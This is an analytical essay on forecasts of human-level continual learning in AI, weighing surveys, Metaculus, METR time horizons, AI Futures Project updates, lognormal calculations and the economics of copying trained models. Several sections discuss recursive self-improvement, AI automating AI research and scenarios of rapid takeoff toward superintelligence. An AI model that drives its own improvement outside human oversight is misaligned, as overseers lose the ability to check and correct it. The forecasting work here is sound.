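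Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. People learn continually, so his AGI would have to as well. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet", and in April he again named it as one of the missing pieces. His forecast therefore assumes that somebody will solve it by 2029. However, the test he proposes for AGI would measure scientific discovery rather than how quickly a system picks up a job. He would train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein did in 1915.

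An individual forecaster can draw on information that surveys and trend lines leave out, such as Sutskever's unpublished research. But nobody else can check such a judgement, and nobody has a track record at forecasting human-level learners, because none has ever arrived. Forecasters also have interests that could bias their predictions, even if they are sincere. Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out", a forecast that would please investors in his company, which is pursuing a different method. Google sells AI built on current methods, and Hassabis, its head of AI research, expects success soon. He has also acknowledged using a more urgent tone to get governments and economists to take the prospect seriously.

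The forecasts by lab staff have the earliest dates. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic told Patel that by the end of 2026 a user would be able to tell an AI to do her taxes. It would go through her email, collect the receipts, ask her about doubtful expenses and file the return. That forecast was about work rather than learning, but some people at the labs also expected continual learning to be solved in 2026. People can disagree about what counts as solved, since agents that keep notes do get better with practice. But by early December no lab had released a system that could learn a job over several months as a person does.

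### Pooled judgement

A pooled forecast combines many people's estimates, usually by taking the median. Their errors tend to cancel out if some people are too optimistic and others too pessimistic for unrelated reasons, but not if they all rely on the same evidence or misunderstand the question in the same way. In that case, their agreement makes the forecast look more reliable than it is.

The best-known surveys ask AI researchers when machines will outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues report a median answer of 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The median moved by 13 years in a single year, so the respondents probably don't have very firm views. Some have also long suspected that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though the evidence comes from a small set of predictions.

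Experts' forecasts can also vary widely around the median. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely it was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

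Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, and the site scores forecasters for accuracy once the answer is known. The median forecast for the arrival of AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasters can revise their dates the day a new model comes out, so the median changes much faster than the results of an annual survey. The site's forecasts have been well calibrated on short-term questions, meaning that events given a 70% chance have happened about 70% of the time.

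The site can't score a question as loose as "When will there be AGI?", so it asks when a system will meet a list of specific requirements. Sarma and colleagues think this makes its dates earlier than the surveys', because a specific list is easier to satisfy than the general idea. Scoring also gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate when the answer may be decades away.

Neither figure is a forecast of when AI will learn as well as people. "Every task" in the survey could include learning a new job, but the question doesn't draw attention to it. To get a pooled forecast of human-level learning, someone could ask when an AI system will first learn the work of the insurer's claims desk from as few cases as able newcomers need. Metaculus could score forecasts on that question, and survey respondents would all have the same event in mind.

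### Models that extend trends

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model took a little over six months to double. To predict a date from this trend, a forecaster chooses the time horizon that would amount to automating software engineering and counts the doublings needed to reach it.

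The forecast date depends heavily on the assumptions. The stricter 80% time horizon reached three hours in April 2026. Suppose a company could do without human programmers only once this horizon reaches a working year, or 2,000 hours. That would take about 9.4 doublings, which would be complete by mid-2029 if each takes four months, or by late 2031 if each takes seven. Requiring three working years instead of one would add six to eleven months.

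In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) changed both assumptions. They shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. They were forecasting an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is earlier than the simple calculation above gives because their model also allows progress to accelerate.

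The measurements have become less precise as the models have improved, because METR had too few long tasks left to tell strong models apart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

By August the AI Futures Project was looking for other trends to extend. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they didn't know which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the labs. If engineers work 1.2 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.2. The forecaster estimates how long that gain takes to double, then keeps doubling it at that rate, to 0.4, 0.8 and so on, until it reaches the level of an automated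 coder. The group also used AI companies' revenue in a similar way.

Three months later the forecast changed sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

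The forecasters ran the model again and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A company would then do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. The largest of their several reasons for the change was METR's report. Its central estimate has a wide range around it, and if the real speed-up is 1.3, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

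None of this evidence measures learning. METR's tasks are separate from one another, so a model gets no credit for doing the tenth faster than the first. Coding uplift and revenue show how useful AI is, regardless of how it acquired its skills. The group also forecasts when AI will beat top experts at virtually everything. As Sarma and colleagues define that milestone, it includes learning new skills, but the group's date isn't based on any measurement of learning.

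ARC-AGI-3 measures learning, but only within a short game, and its scores rose sharply within a few months. A forecaster in July 2026 would have had almost no trend to extend, and by October the scores were already near the maximum.

### Turning "5 to 20 years" into probabilities

To illustrate what Sutskever's range might imply, we can assume a 10% chance that the learner arrives within 5 years and a 90% chance that it arrives within 20. We can also assume that the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows the usual bell curve. This calculation is not Sutskever's own.

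A lognormal distribution treats halving and doubling alike. Five years is half of 10 and 20 is twice 10, so the median is 10 years, or late 2035. On a bell curve, the 90th percentile lies about 1.28 standard deviations above the middle. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore

σ = ln(20/10) / 1.28 ≈ 0.54

and the chance that the learner arrives within t years is

P(t) = Φ( (ln t − ln 10) / 0.54 )

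where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For late 2032, t is 7, the expression in brackets is about −0.66, and the chance is about 25%. For late 2040, t is 15 and the chance is about 77%.

A year has now passed without a human-level learner, but this barely changes the forecast. The distribution put the chance of one arriving in the first year at only about 1 in 100,000, so ruling that year out and rescaling the rest moves the median by less than an hour. If there were still no such learner in late 2030, the median would move only about eight months, to the summer of 2036. A year or two without one is therefore no reason for a business to relax its planning. New evidence about how well systems learn should change the forecast much more than the passage of time does.

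A company's silence is stronger evidence against a release by a given date when that date is close. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) put the chance that Sutskever's company would release or announce anything in 2026 at 38% in August, during the launch rumours, and at 3% in late November. It also forecast that the company would reach a frontier-class model around June 2030, close to the early end of Sutskever's range, although such a model wouldn't necessarily learn as people do.

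The hazard rate is the chance that a learner arrives in the coming year if none has arrived yet. In this example it is about 0.1% for the year from late 2026, 8% for the year from late 2030 and 14% for the year from late 2035, and it levels off at about 15% around 2040. Patel also describes AGI timelines as "lognormal", but he expects the hazard rate to fall after 2030, when labs can no longer increase the computing power used in training so quickly. With his median of seven years, a lognormal's hazard rate could peak that early only if the distribution were much wider, with perhaps a 10% chance of arrival within two years and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25.

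The probabilities also depend on which percentiles Sutskever's range represents. If he meant that the date was as likely to fall outside the range as inside it, 5 and 20 years would be the 25th and 75th percentiles. The median would still be late 2035, but the chance of human-level learners by late 2032 would rise from 25% to 36%, and the chance by late 2040 would fall from 77% to 65%.

Neither reading comes close to the AI Futures Project's forecast. In the original example, the chance of a learner before 2028 is about 0.2%, whereas Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by then. The two forecasts are about slightly different events, and the 0.2% figure is so low largely because of the lognormal shape, but the gap is far too big for definitions alone to explain.

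### How earlier forecasts turned out

Over the 18 months to October 2026, most forecasters expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the largest errors among the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a forecaster would have done fairly well by expecting what these leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

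| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
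| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published an AI solution in September 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were above average but still much too low. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so his numbers often fell halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also overlooked that on a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. But he may have been too optimistic about revenue, for which his median forecast was $225 billion at the end of 2026. He and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

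An earlier tournament had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models did better than forecasters expected on several benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

The most aggressive forecasters were closer, though they erred in the other direction, expecting progress to be faster than it was. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting it at $38 billion a year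 in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

Apart from the mathematics problem, the measures in the table are quantities that people were already tracking. Forecasters predicted the direction of change correctly but misjudged its speed. Nobody has a comparable series for learning a job over several months, so these errors are weak grounds for moving every forecast date for a human-level learner earlier. Sutskever says that nobody yet knows how to build the system he has in mind. If he is right, the labs could beat every revenue forecast for ten years without producing a learner, or somebody could find the method next spring. Sarma and colleagues add that skill at short-term questions may not carry over to events without precedent. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely about the long-run risks of AI after months of discussion.

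Forecasts of inventions have also been much too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Unless systems that keep good notes count as continual learners, the lab staff who expected continual learning to be solved in 2026 seem to have been too early as well.

The mathematics forecast is still the best reason to take the recent record seriously. A famous problem is either solved or not, so forecasters had no gradually rising score to watch, and the researchers' median was wrong by about 28 years. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Many people now expect a similar gap between learning a game in one session and learning a job over a year, and they could be just as wrong.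 But the progress Todd describes came from extending methods that the labs already had in early 2025. It is a good guide to when a human-level learner will arrive only if those methods, or the automated researchers they may produce, are enough to build one.

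## Arguments for an earlier or a later date

People disagree about the date mostly because they disagree about whether the methods labs already use can produce a human-level learner and, if not, how long it would take to find another method. In December 2025, Patel thought human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published eleven months later, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks current models learn badly, but he moved to an earlier date because AI might find the remedy.

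### What the labs are buying

Patel argued for a late date because the labs were spending money on reinforcement-learning environments, which teach a model one skill at a time. Patel reasoned that this money would be wasted if models were soon going to learn on the job by themselves. At a dinner Patel described, a biologist said that AI would struggle with part of her work, deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody can afford to build a training pipeline for every such detail of every job.

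Spending on an environment isn't wasted if the environment pays for itself before an AI that learns as well as people arrives. Suppose a lab pays $1 million for a set of bookkeeping tasks, and the improved model earns it an extra $200,000 a month. The lab recovers the cost in five months, so it should buy the tasks even if it expects such an AI in two years. Its purchases are therefore evidence of what it expects over the next several months, but only very weak evidence of what it expects by 2029.

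Patel considered two other replies. One is that teaching a skill once, centrally, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools such as web browsers, but not for the company-specific knowledge that most jobs require. The other is that labs are training skills into models to create an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to learn from experience. He answered that automating a researcher like Ilya Sutskever doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides. That's a good objection to the reply as stated, but labs also need customers who want slides, because their payments fund the research.

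The spending continued in 2026. In January, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, described the labs as "laser focused" on scaling up reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about how labs train models, reported in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that by October several sellers of training data had passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue. He added that much of the data labs buy is poor, but that the leading labs still see a clear return on it.

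A return doesn't show whether the skills transfer to other work, because a lab could profit from the practised tasks alone. Patel gives some evidence of transfer in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he points out that developers first built reasoning models around school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models then proved useful in many other fields. But in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), he doubted that models had become much better at learning from limited data during training, and thought developers had mostly given them wider and better data. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, later compared the datasets and model designs of 2019 to 2026, and found that the data explained more of the progress in pre-training than the designs did.

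Patel was right that the models of 2025 needed people to train skills into them, and he is probably still right about those of 2026. His argument doesn't establish how long models will need this.

### Whether current methods are petering out

Sutskever predicted that current methods will "peter out". He claimed that progress will eventually slow and that it won't lead to a human-level learner, but he gave no date for the slowdown.

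Language models showed no sign of hitting a ceiling in 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude for about six weeks, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as roughly 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI separately released Lean-checked proofs of a famous conjecture in the theory of computation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities useful for AI research are also improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

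In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, consider it possible that rapid progress will last at least until the end of the decade, and equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then.

Sutskever told Patel that companies could stall and still earn a stupendous amount, so revenue doesn't test his prediction. It is a better test of Patel's. In December 2025 Patel argued that the labs earned so little because their models were nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers, and he expected the labs to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined revenue rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, so revenue is well ahead of his schedule. It is still at most about 1% of the tens of trillions of dollars that he estimates knowledge workers earn.

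The mathematical results are only partial evidence against Sutskever's second claim, that models resemble a student who has memorized every technique and can't go beyond them. Nobody can memorize the proof of an open conjecture, so Claude must have combined known ideas in a way that no mathematician had. That is more transfer than Sutskever's comparison suggests. But developers can produce endless graded practice more easily in mathematics than in any other subject, because a computer can check the answers. People also still choose the problems and supply initial strategies. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

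Neither of them is talking about learning on the job. Testing that would require measuring whether Claude was faster at mathematics at the end of the six weeks than at the start, and whether it kept the improvement for its next project. Patel observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as his video editor. Sutskever's second claim has held up fairly well over the year.

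### Making do with memory and faster retraining

Perhaps no separate breakthrough is necessary. Lambert has argued since 2025 that Patel mistook an engineering problem for a learning problem, and that a useful learner doesn't have to learn the way people do. Very few people have put everything relevant to their job into a form that a model can read, so it's unsurprising that the model works like someone new to the job. A strong reasoning model with enough of that material and good tools for searching it should appear to learn continually, even if its weights don't change.

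On ARC-AGI-3, the best models reached human efficiency once they could keep their earlier reasoning, as one would expect if Lambert is right. The results on *Continual Learning Exam* are less encouraging. The best agent finished only 28 of 120 series of assignments, though the benchmark doesn't separate the ability to learn from the difficulty of the assignments. The hardest case for Lambert is knowledge that nobody has written down. A video editor's sense of when a joke has gone on too long isn't in any company's files, so connecting the model to more files won't supply it.

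Lambert conceded in *What comes next with reinforcement learning* that a model able to update its own weights by detecting how it failed would need an innovation far less predictable than the ones behind reasoning models. So he and Patel agree more than they seem to about what current models lack, but they disagree about how much work those models can do without it.

Developers could also retrain models so often that the difference between retraining and continual learning stops mattering. Patel discussed this in September 2026 with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's account of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tests a new version of its model every five hours, releases it if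 it has improved and otherwise discards it. 张 also reports that the three researchers expect the interval between new models to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point they would call continual learning solved.

They also explained why nobody can do this yet for a single company. O'Neill said that after a few hundred small updates a model begins to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, so it does less damage but can add only a little knowledge. Millidge said that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, so developers have to start again with a new one.

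Faster retraining would shorten the delay between an event and the model's learning from it, but wouldn't reduce the number of examples the model needs. An insurer that has handled thirty claims under a new policy has only thirty examples, however often the developer trains on them. Memory and retraining probably aren't enough for the rare and local parts of jobs, but they may well be enough for common jobs with millions of logged sessions, where the arrival of a true human-level learner might go almost unnoticed.

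### AI that looks for the missing method

The strongest reason to expect an earlier date is that AI has started to speed up AI research. This is called recursive self-improvement (RSI) when each model helps build a better one that helps even more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its estimate led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts to earlier dates. By Anthropic's own count, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February.

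A doubling is more impressive than it sounds, because researchers control only part of what makes models better. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give the yearly growth in "effective compute":

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

To go twice as fast, a lab has to fit two years of growth into one. One year's growth is a factor of 11.25, so two years' growth is a factor of 11.25² ≈ 127. Hardware and spending still contribute a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, so better algorithms have to contribute 127 / 3.75 ≈ 34, up from 3. Since 34 is about 3 to the power of 3.2, algorithms must improve 3.2 times as fast as before.

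Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar figure of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 for uncertainty. She then converts this into extra research labour. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Discovering things two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her rough estimate is that Anthropic has the equivalent of ten times as much research labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

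The estimated acceleration used as the starting number is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). With 1.4, the arithmetic above gives a labour increase of about 3.5 rather than ten. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But even 1.4 is above the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

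If the search for a human-level learner also went twice as fast from now on, the median date in the earlier illustration of Sutskever's forecast would move from late 2035, nine years away, to the middle of 2031. But it isn't clear that the search is the sort of research that AI speeds up.

In December 2025 Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give that ability to other AIs. After watching AI in mathematics, he now thinks it could. He argues that this kind of ability is even more useful to a lab than to a mathematician, because a lab wants a recipe that works and doesn't much care about the theory. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic believes the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have been invented two years earlier. Researchers already had its main ingredient, a mechanism called attention,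 and a tireless system that had read everything might have worked out the design sooner.

It would also need a way to tell when it had succeeded. Patel suggests several measurements that apply to any kind of AI, including how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. Cindy Wu objected, in a comment he answers, that most of the work is choosing a measurement that a system can't satisfy by a shortcut. The results on ARC-AGI-3 somewhat support her. It measures exactly what Patel proposes, and scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within the year, but no system can yet learn to edit his videos.

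Models may also be weaker at judging research than at carrying it out. Schulman said in the September discussion that each new model impresses people at first and then starts to seem slow-witted. He thinks this may happen more times than they expect, because poor judgement still limits what models can do in research and engineering, as 张 reports. Millidge said that to keep improving without people, AI would have to repeatedly set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and choose the next goal without going off course. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

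Poor judgement matters less when experiments take little time and compute, because a lab can try every proposal and keep the best one. It matters a great deal when each trial takes months of training, or when the goal itself is in doubt. O'Neill's example is the origin of GPT. While DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games, Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. DeepMind would not have found that method by improving the scores it was working on. O'Neill fears that progress could stall because it requires a new basic method that existing AI cannot invent. Lambert expects a similar limit. He thinks labs will automate much pre-training research on the current class of models within two or three years, but that this will not make the models very different in nature.

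AI could greatly speed up the arrival of a method that combines known ideas and proves useful in small experiments. Automated researchers could refine thousands of ideas like continual backpropagation and Nested Learning. But if the method depends on a question that nobody is asking, ten times as much research labour may help very little. People who have thought about this at length still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass all human experts in a rapid burst of progress before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

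### How long a new paradigm takes

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that human-level learners need not be decades away, even if current methods fall short. He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, which says that something can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years ago and nothing as important has replaced it, so by this rule the median wait for its successor is nine more years.

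The rule gives a full set of probabilities. If a state of affairs has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

P = a / (a + t)

A 25% chance that it ends within t years means that P is 0.75, so t is a third of a. Alexander therefore gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years, and of one as big as deep learning within about five. The table extends his calculation to other starting points.

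| What has lasted | Years so far | 25% chance of ending within | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advance since reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| No advance as big as the transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| No advance as big as modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| No cure for catastrophic forgetting (1989) | 37 | 12 years | 37 years | 111 years |

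The last row shows the problem with the method. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and researchers have been trying to solve it ever since. Lindy's Law applies as naturally to an unsolved problem as to a successful design, and it gives a much longer wait when applied that way. The answer depends on which row is used, and the law gives no basis for choosing one. The 75% column also shows that there is a fair chance of a very long wait as well as a short one.

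Alexander gives more specific reasons to expect fast progress. The number of AI researchers has grown enormously, which should make up for the easy ideas having been used. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but labs spent most of that time building up computing power they now have, so they could scale up a new method quickly. Steven Byrnes goes much further in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks a new kind of AI might go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with only 0 to 30 person-years of work. He admits this belief is unusual, and nothing in the history of language models resembles such a jump.

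One of Alexander's points also supports a later date. He says labs won't risk much on new paradigms while scaling still works, and will try the proposals they already have once it stops. If so, the successes of 2026 postponed the search for a new method, at least at the largest labs. A few months of what he calls "confusion" would then be enough to find a replacement only if one of the existing proposals is good. Still, his main conclusion holds. Needing a new method is a reason to spread one's probabilities widely, with a substantial share before 2032, rather than to assume the date is far off.

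### What could slow things down

Spending on hardware can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. A company that spent $50 billion this year would have to spend nearly $2 trillion four years from now. If spending levelled off, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3). On a logarithmic scale, the usual one for comparing exponential trends, that is about 60% of the former speed. The true slowdown would be greater, because researchers, including automated ones, need more computing power to test more ideas. Cotra's square-root rule implies that ten times the labour with the same computers yields only about three times the discoveries.

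Sutskever raised the possibility in his interview with Patel that human neurons compute more than people assume. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, and needed five to eight layers to do it well. A unit in a language model does one simple sum. If people need that extra complexity to learn, matching a brain would take far more computing power than is usually estimated.

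Even if the brain does far more computation than is commonly guessed, that wouldn't necessarily mean a long delay. A common guess is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or about 6 × 10^23 over 20 years. The largest training runs of 2025 used several hundred times as much. If the guess is a thousand times too low, those runs were too small by a factor of only about two to five. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, and at that rate labs would close the gap in about a year. If the guess is a million times too low, closing the gap would take about six years, or much longer if spending had levelled off by then. And much of what a neuron does may have nothing to do with learning, since it also has to keep itself alive.

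Labs or governments could also act together to slow or even pause the development of frontier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that either would push the dates back. For example, a law could make every lab wait two or three months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The effect of such a wait depends on how quickly the lab produces each new generation. If a generation takes six months, adding two or three months slows progress by a quarter to a third, and the tenth generation would arrive about two years late. If automated research cut the cycle to one month, the same wait would stretch it to three or four months, slowing progress to a third or a quarter of its speed. Such a rule would therefore have little effect on a forecast of gradual progress toward 2040, but a large effect on one in which AI builds its successors during 2027.

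Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, would pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) are ready for it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Such a pause would directly restrict the search for a better way to learn, whereas a limit on computing power would leave people free to search using small models. The pause would also be harder to enforce than a limit on computing power. An inspector can find a data centre, but the published work on learning weights has mostly used models small enough for a university to run, and a rule written for frontier labs might not cover the people who find the method.

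## From the first learner to deployment at scale

The first human-level learner would know few jobs when released. Once it had learned one, though, its owner could copy the weights and notes that hold the skill onto as many computers as the owner could afford. The owner might also be able to merge what many copies had learned in different places into one model. An insurer that spends six months training a human claims handler, by contrast, gets one claims handler and has to start from the beginning with the next trainee.

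### Copying and merging

Copying a model is about as easy as copying any other file. Genewein and colleagues point out that the copy includes the system's memory as well as its code, so an owner could start a thousand experienced instances on Monday, shut them down on Friday and lose nothing. Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines firms copying whole teams that have worked well together, though he was only 25% sure that his essay roughly described how such firms would operate. Copying also makes hiring less risky. An employer can't know for sure how good a candidate is until she has been in the job for a while, but it can test one instance of a model and then start more of the same.

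Merging is harder, because the copies stop being identical as soon as they start to learn. Patel describes a scheme that Beren Millidge suggested to him, in which agents do paid jobs, then bring what they have learned back to a "hive mind", a central model that trains on all of it in batches. For example, 1,000 copies might each work at a different claims desk for a week and send back their records. The developer would then send out an improved model for the following week.

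One candidate for the training step is on-policy self-distillation, which Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, thinks could move the lessons of a session into the weights. It uses the same model twice. The "teacher" has the record of the whole week in its input and the "student" doesn't. The student works on a claim, and at each word the training program compares the probabilities that the two give to every possible next word. In its usual form, training tries to reduce the sum of these differences:

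L = Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ p(· | x, c, y₍<ₜ₎) )

Here x is the claim, c is the week's record, and y₍<ₜ₎ is what the student has written so far. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they agree. Suppose a garage inflated its estimates all week. When a new claim names that garage, the teacher might give "inspect the car" an 80% chance and the student only 10%. Training raises the student's probability until the student sends an inspector without having read the record.

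The student gets a correction at every word instead of one score at the end, and nobody has to grade its work. It also doesn't have to memorize the week's transcript, most of which is useless. But the method can pass on only what the model learned during the session, and the corrections become less helpful once the student has taken a wrong approach that the teacher would never have taken.

Combining what models learn in many workplaces brings further problems. Genewein and colleagues note that identical instances of a model could average the updates to their weights and share the result. But if two insurers have contradictory rules, their updates could cancel out and the model would learn neither rule. They also caution that a model may not be able to learn from someone else's decisions just by watching them. A claims handler may have rejected a claim because of a phone call that isn't in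 the record, and a model trained on that record could learn to reject similar claims for no good reason.

| Step in the scheme | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start thousands of identical instances | Routine |
| Do real jobs and record the work | Routine where current agents can do the job |
| Learn during a session | Works while the relevant record fits in the model's input |
| Train the lessons into shared weights | Works for narrow tasks with very many users |
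| Merge lessons from many different jobs without losing old skills | Nobody has shown this at scale |
| Send the new model to every workplace | Routine, apart from testing it |

Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, comes closest to the full loop. It learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns only which suggestions programmers accept. Others are trying to build models that learn about one organization. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a start-up called Noeri that has raised $110 million to do this and has given few technical details.

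### When copying makes up for slow learning

Suppose an insurer needs 1,000 claims handlers and spends $50,000 to train each one. The total is $50 million. Suppose also that a machine learns so inefficiently that teaching it the job costs 100 times as much as teaching a person. That is $5 million, but the insurer pays it once. Spread over 1,000 copies, it comes to $5,000 each, a tenth of the human figure. If c is the cost of training one person, k is how many times more the machine costs, and N is the number of workers, the machine is cheaper when

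k × c < N × c, or N > k

The machine therefore breaks even at 100 copies, whatever it costs to train a person. This is why a developer can tolerate poor sample efficiency, within limits. Patel mentions a figure of one millionth of human efficiency for models in training. If costs rose in proportion, the machine would break even at a million copies, and most occupations in the United States employ fewer people than that. But practice on a computer usually costs much less than practice on real customers, so the ratio of costs should be much smaller than the ratio of examples.

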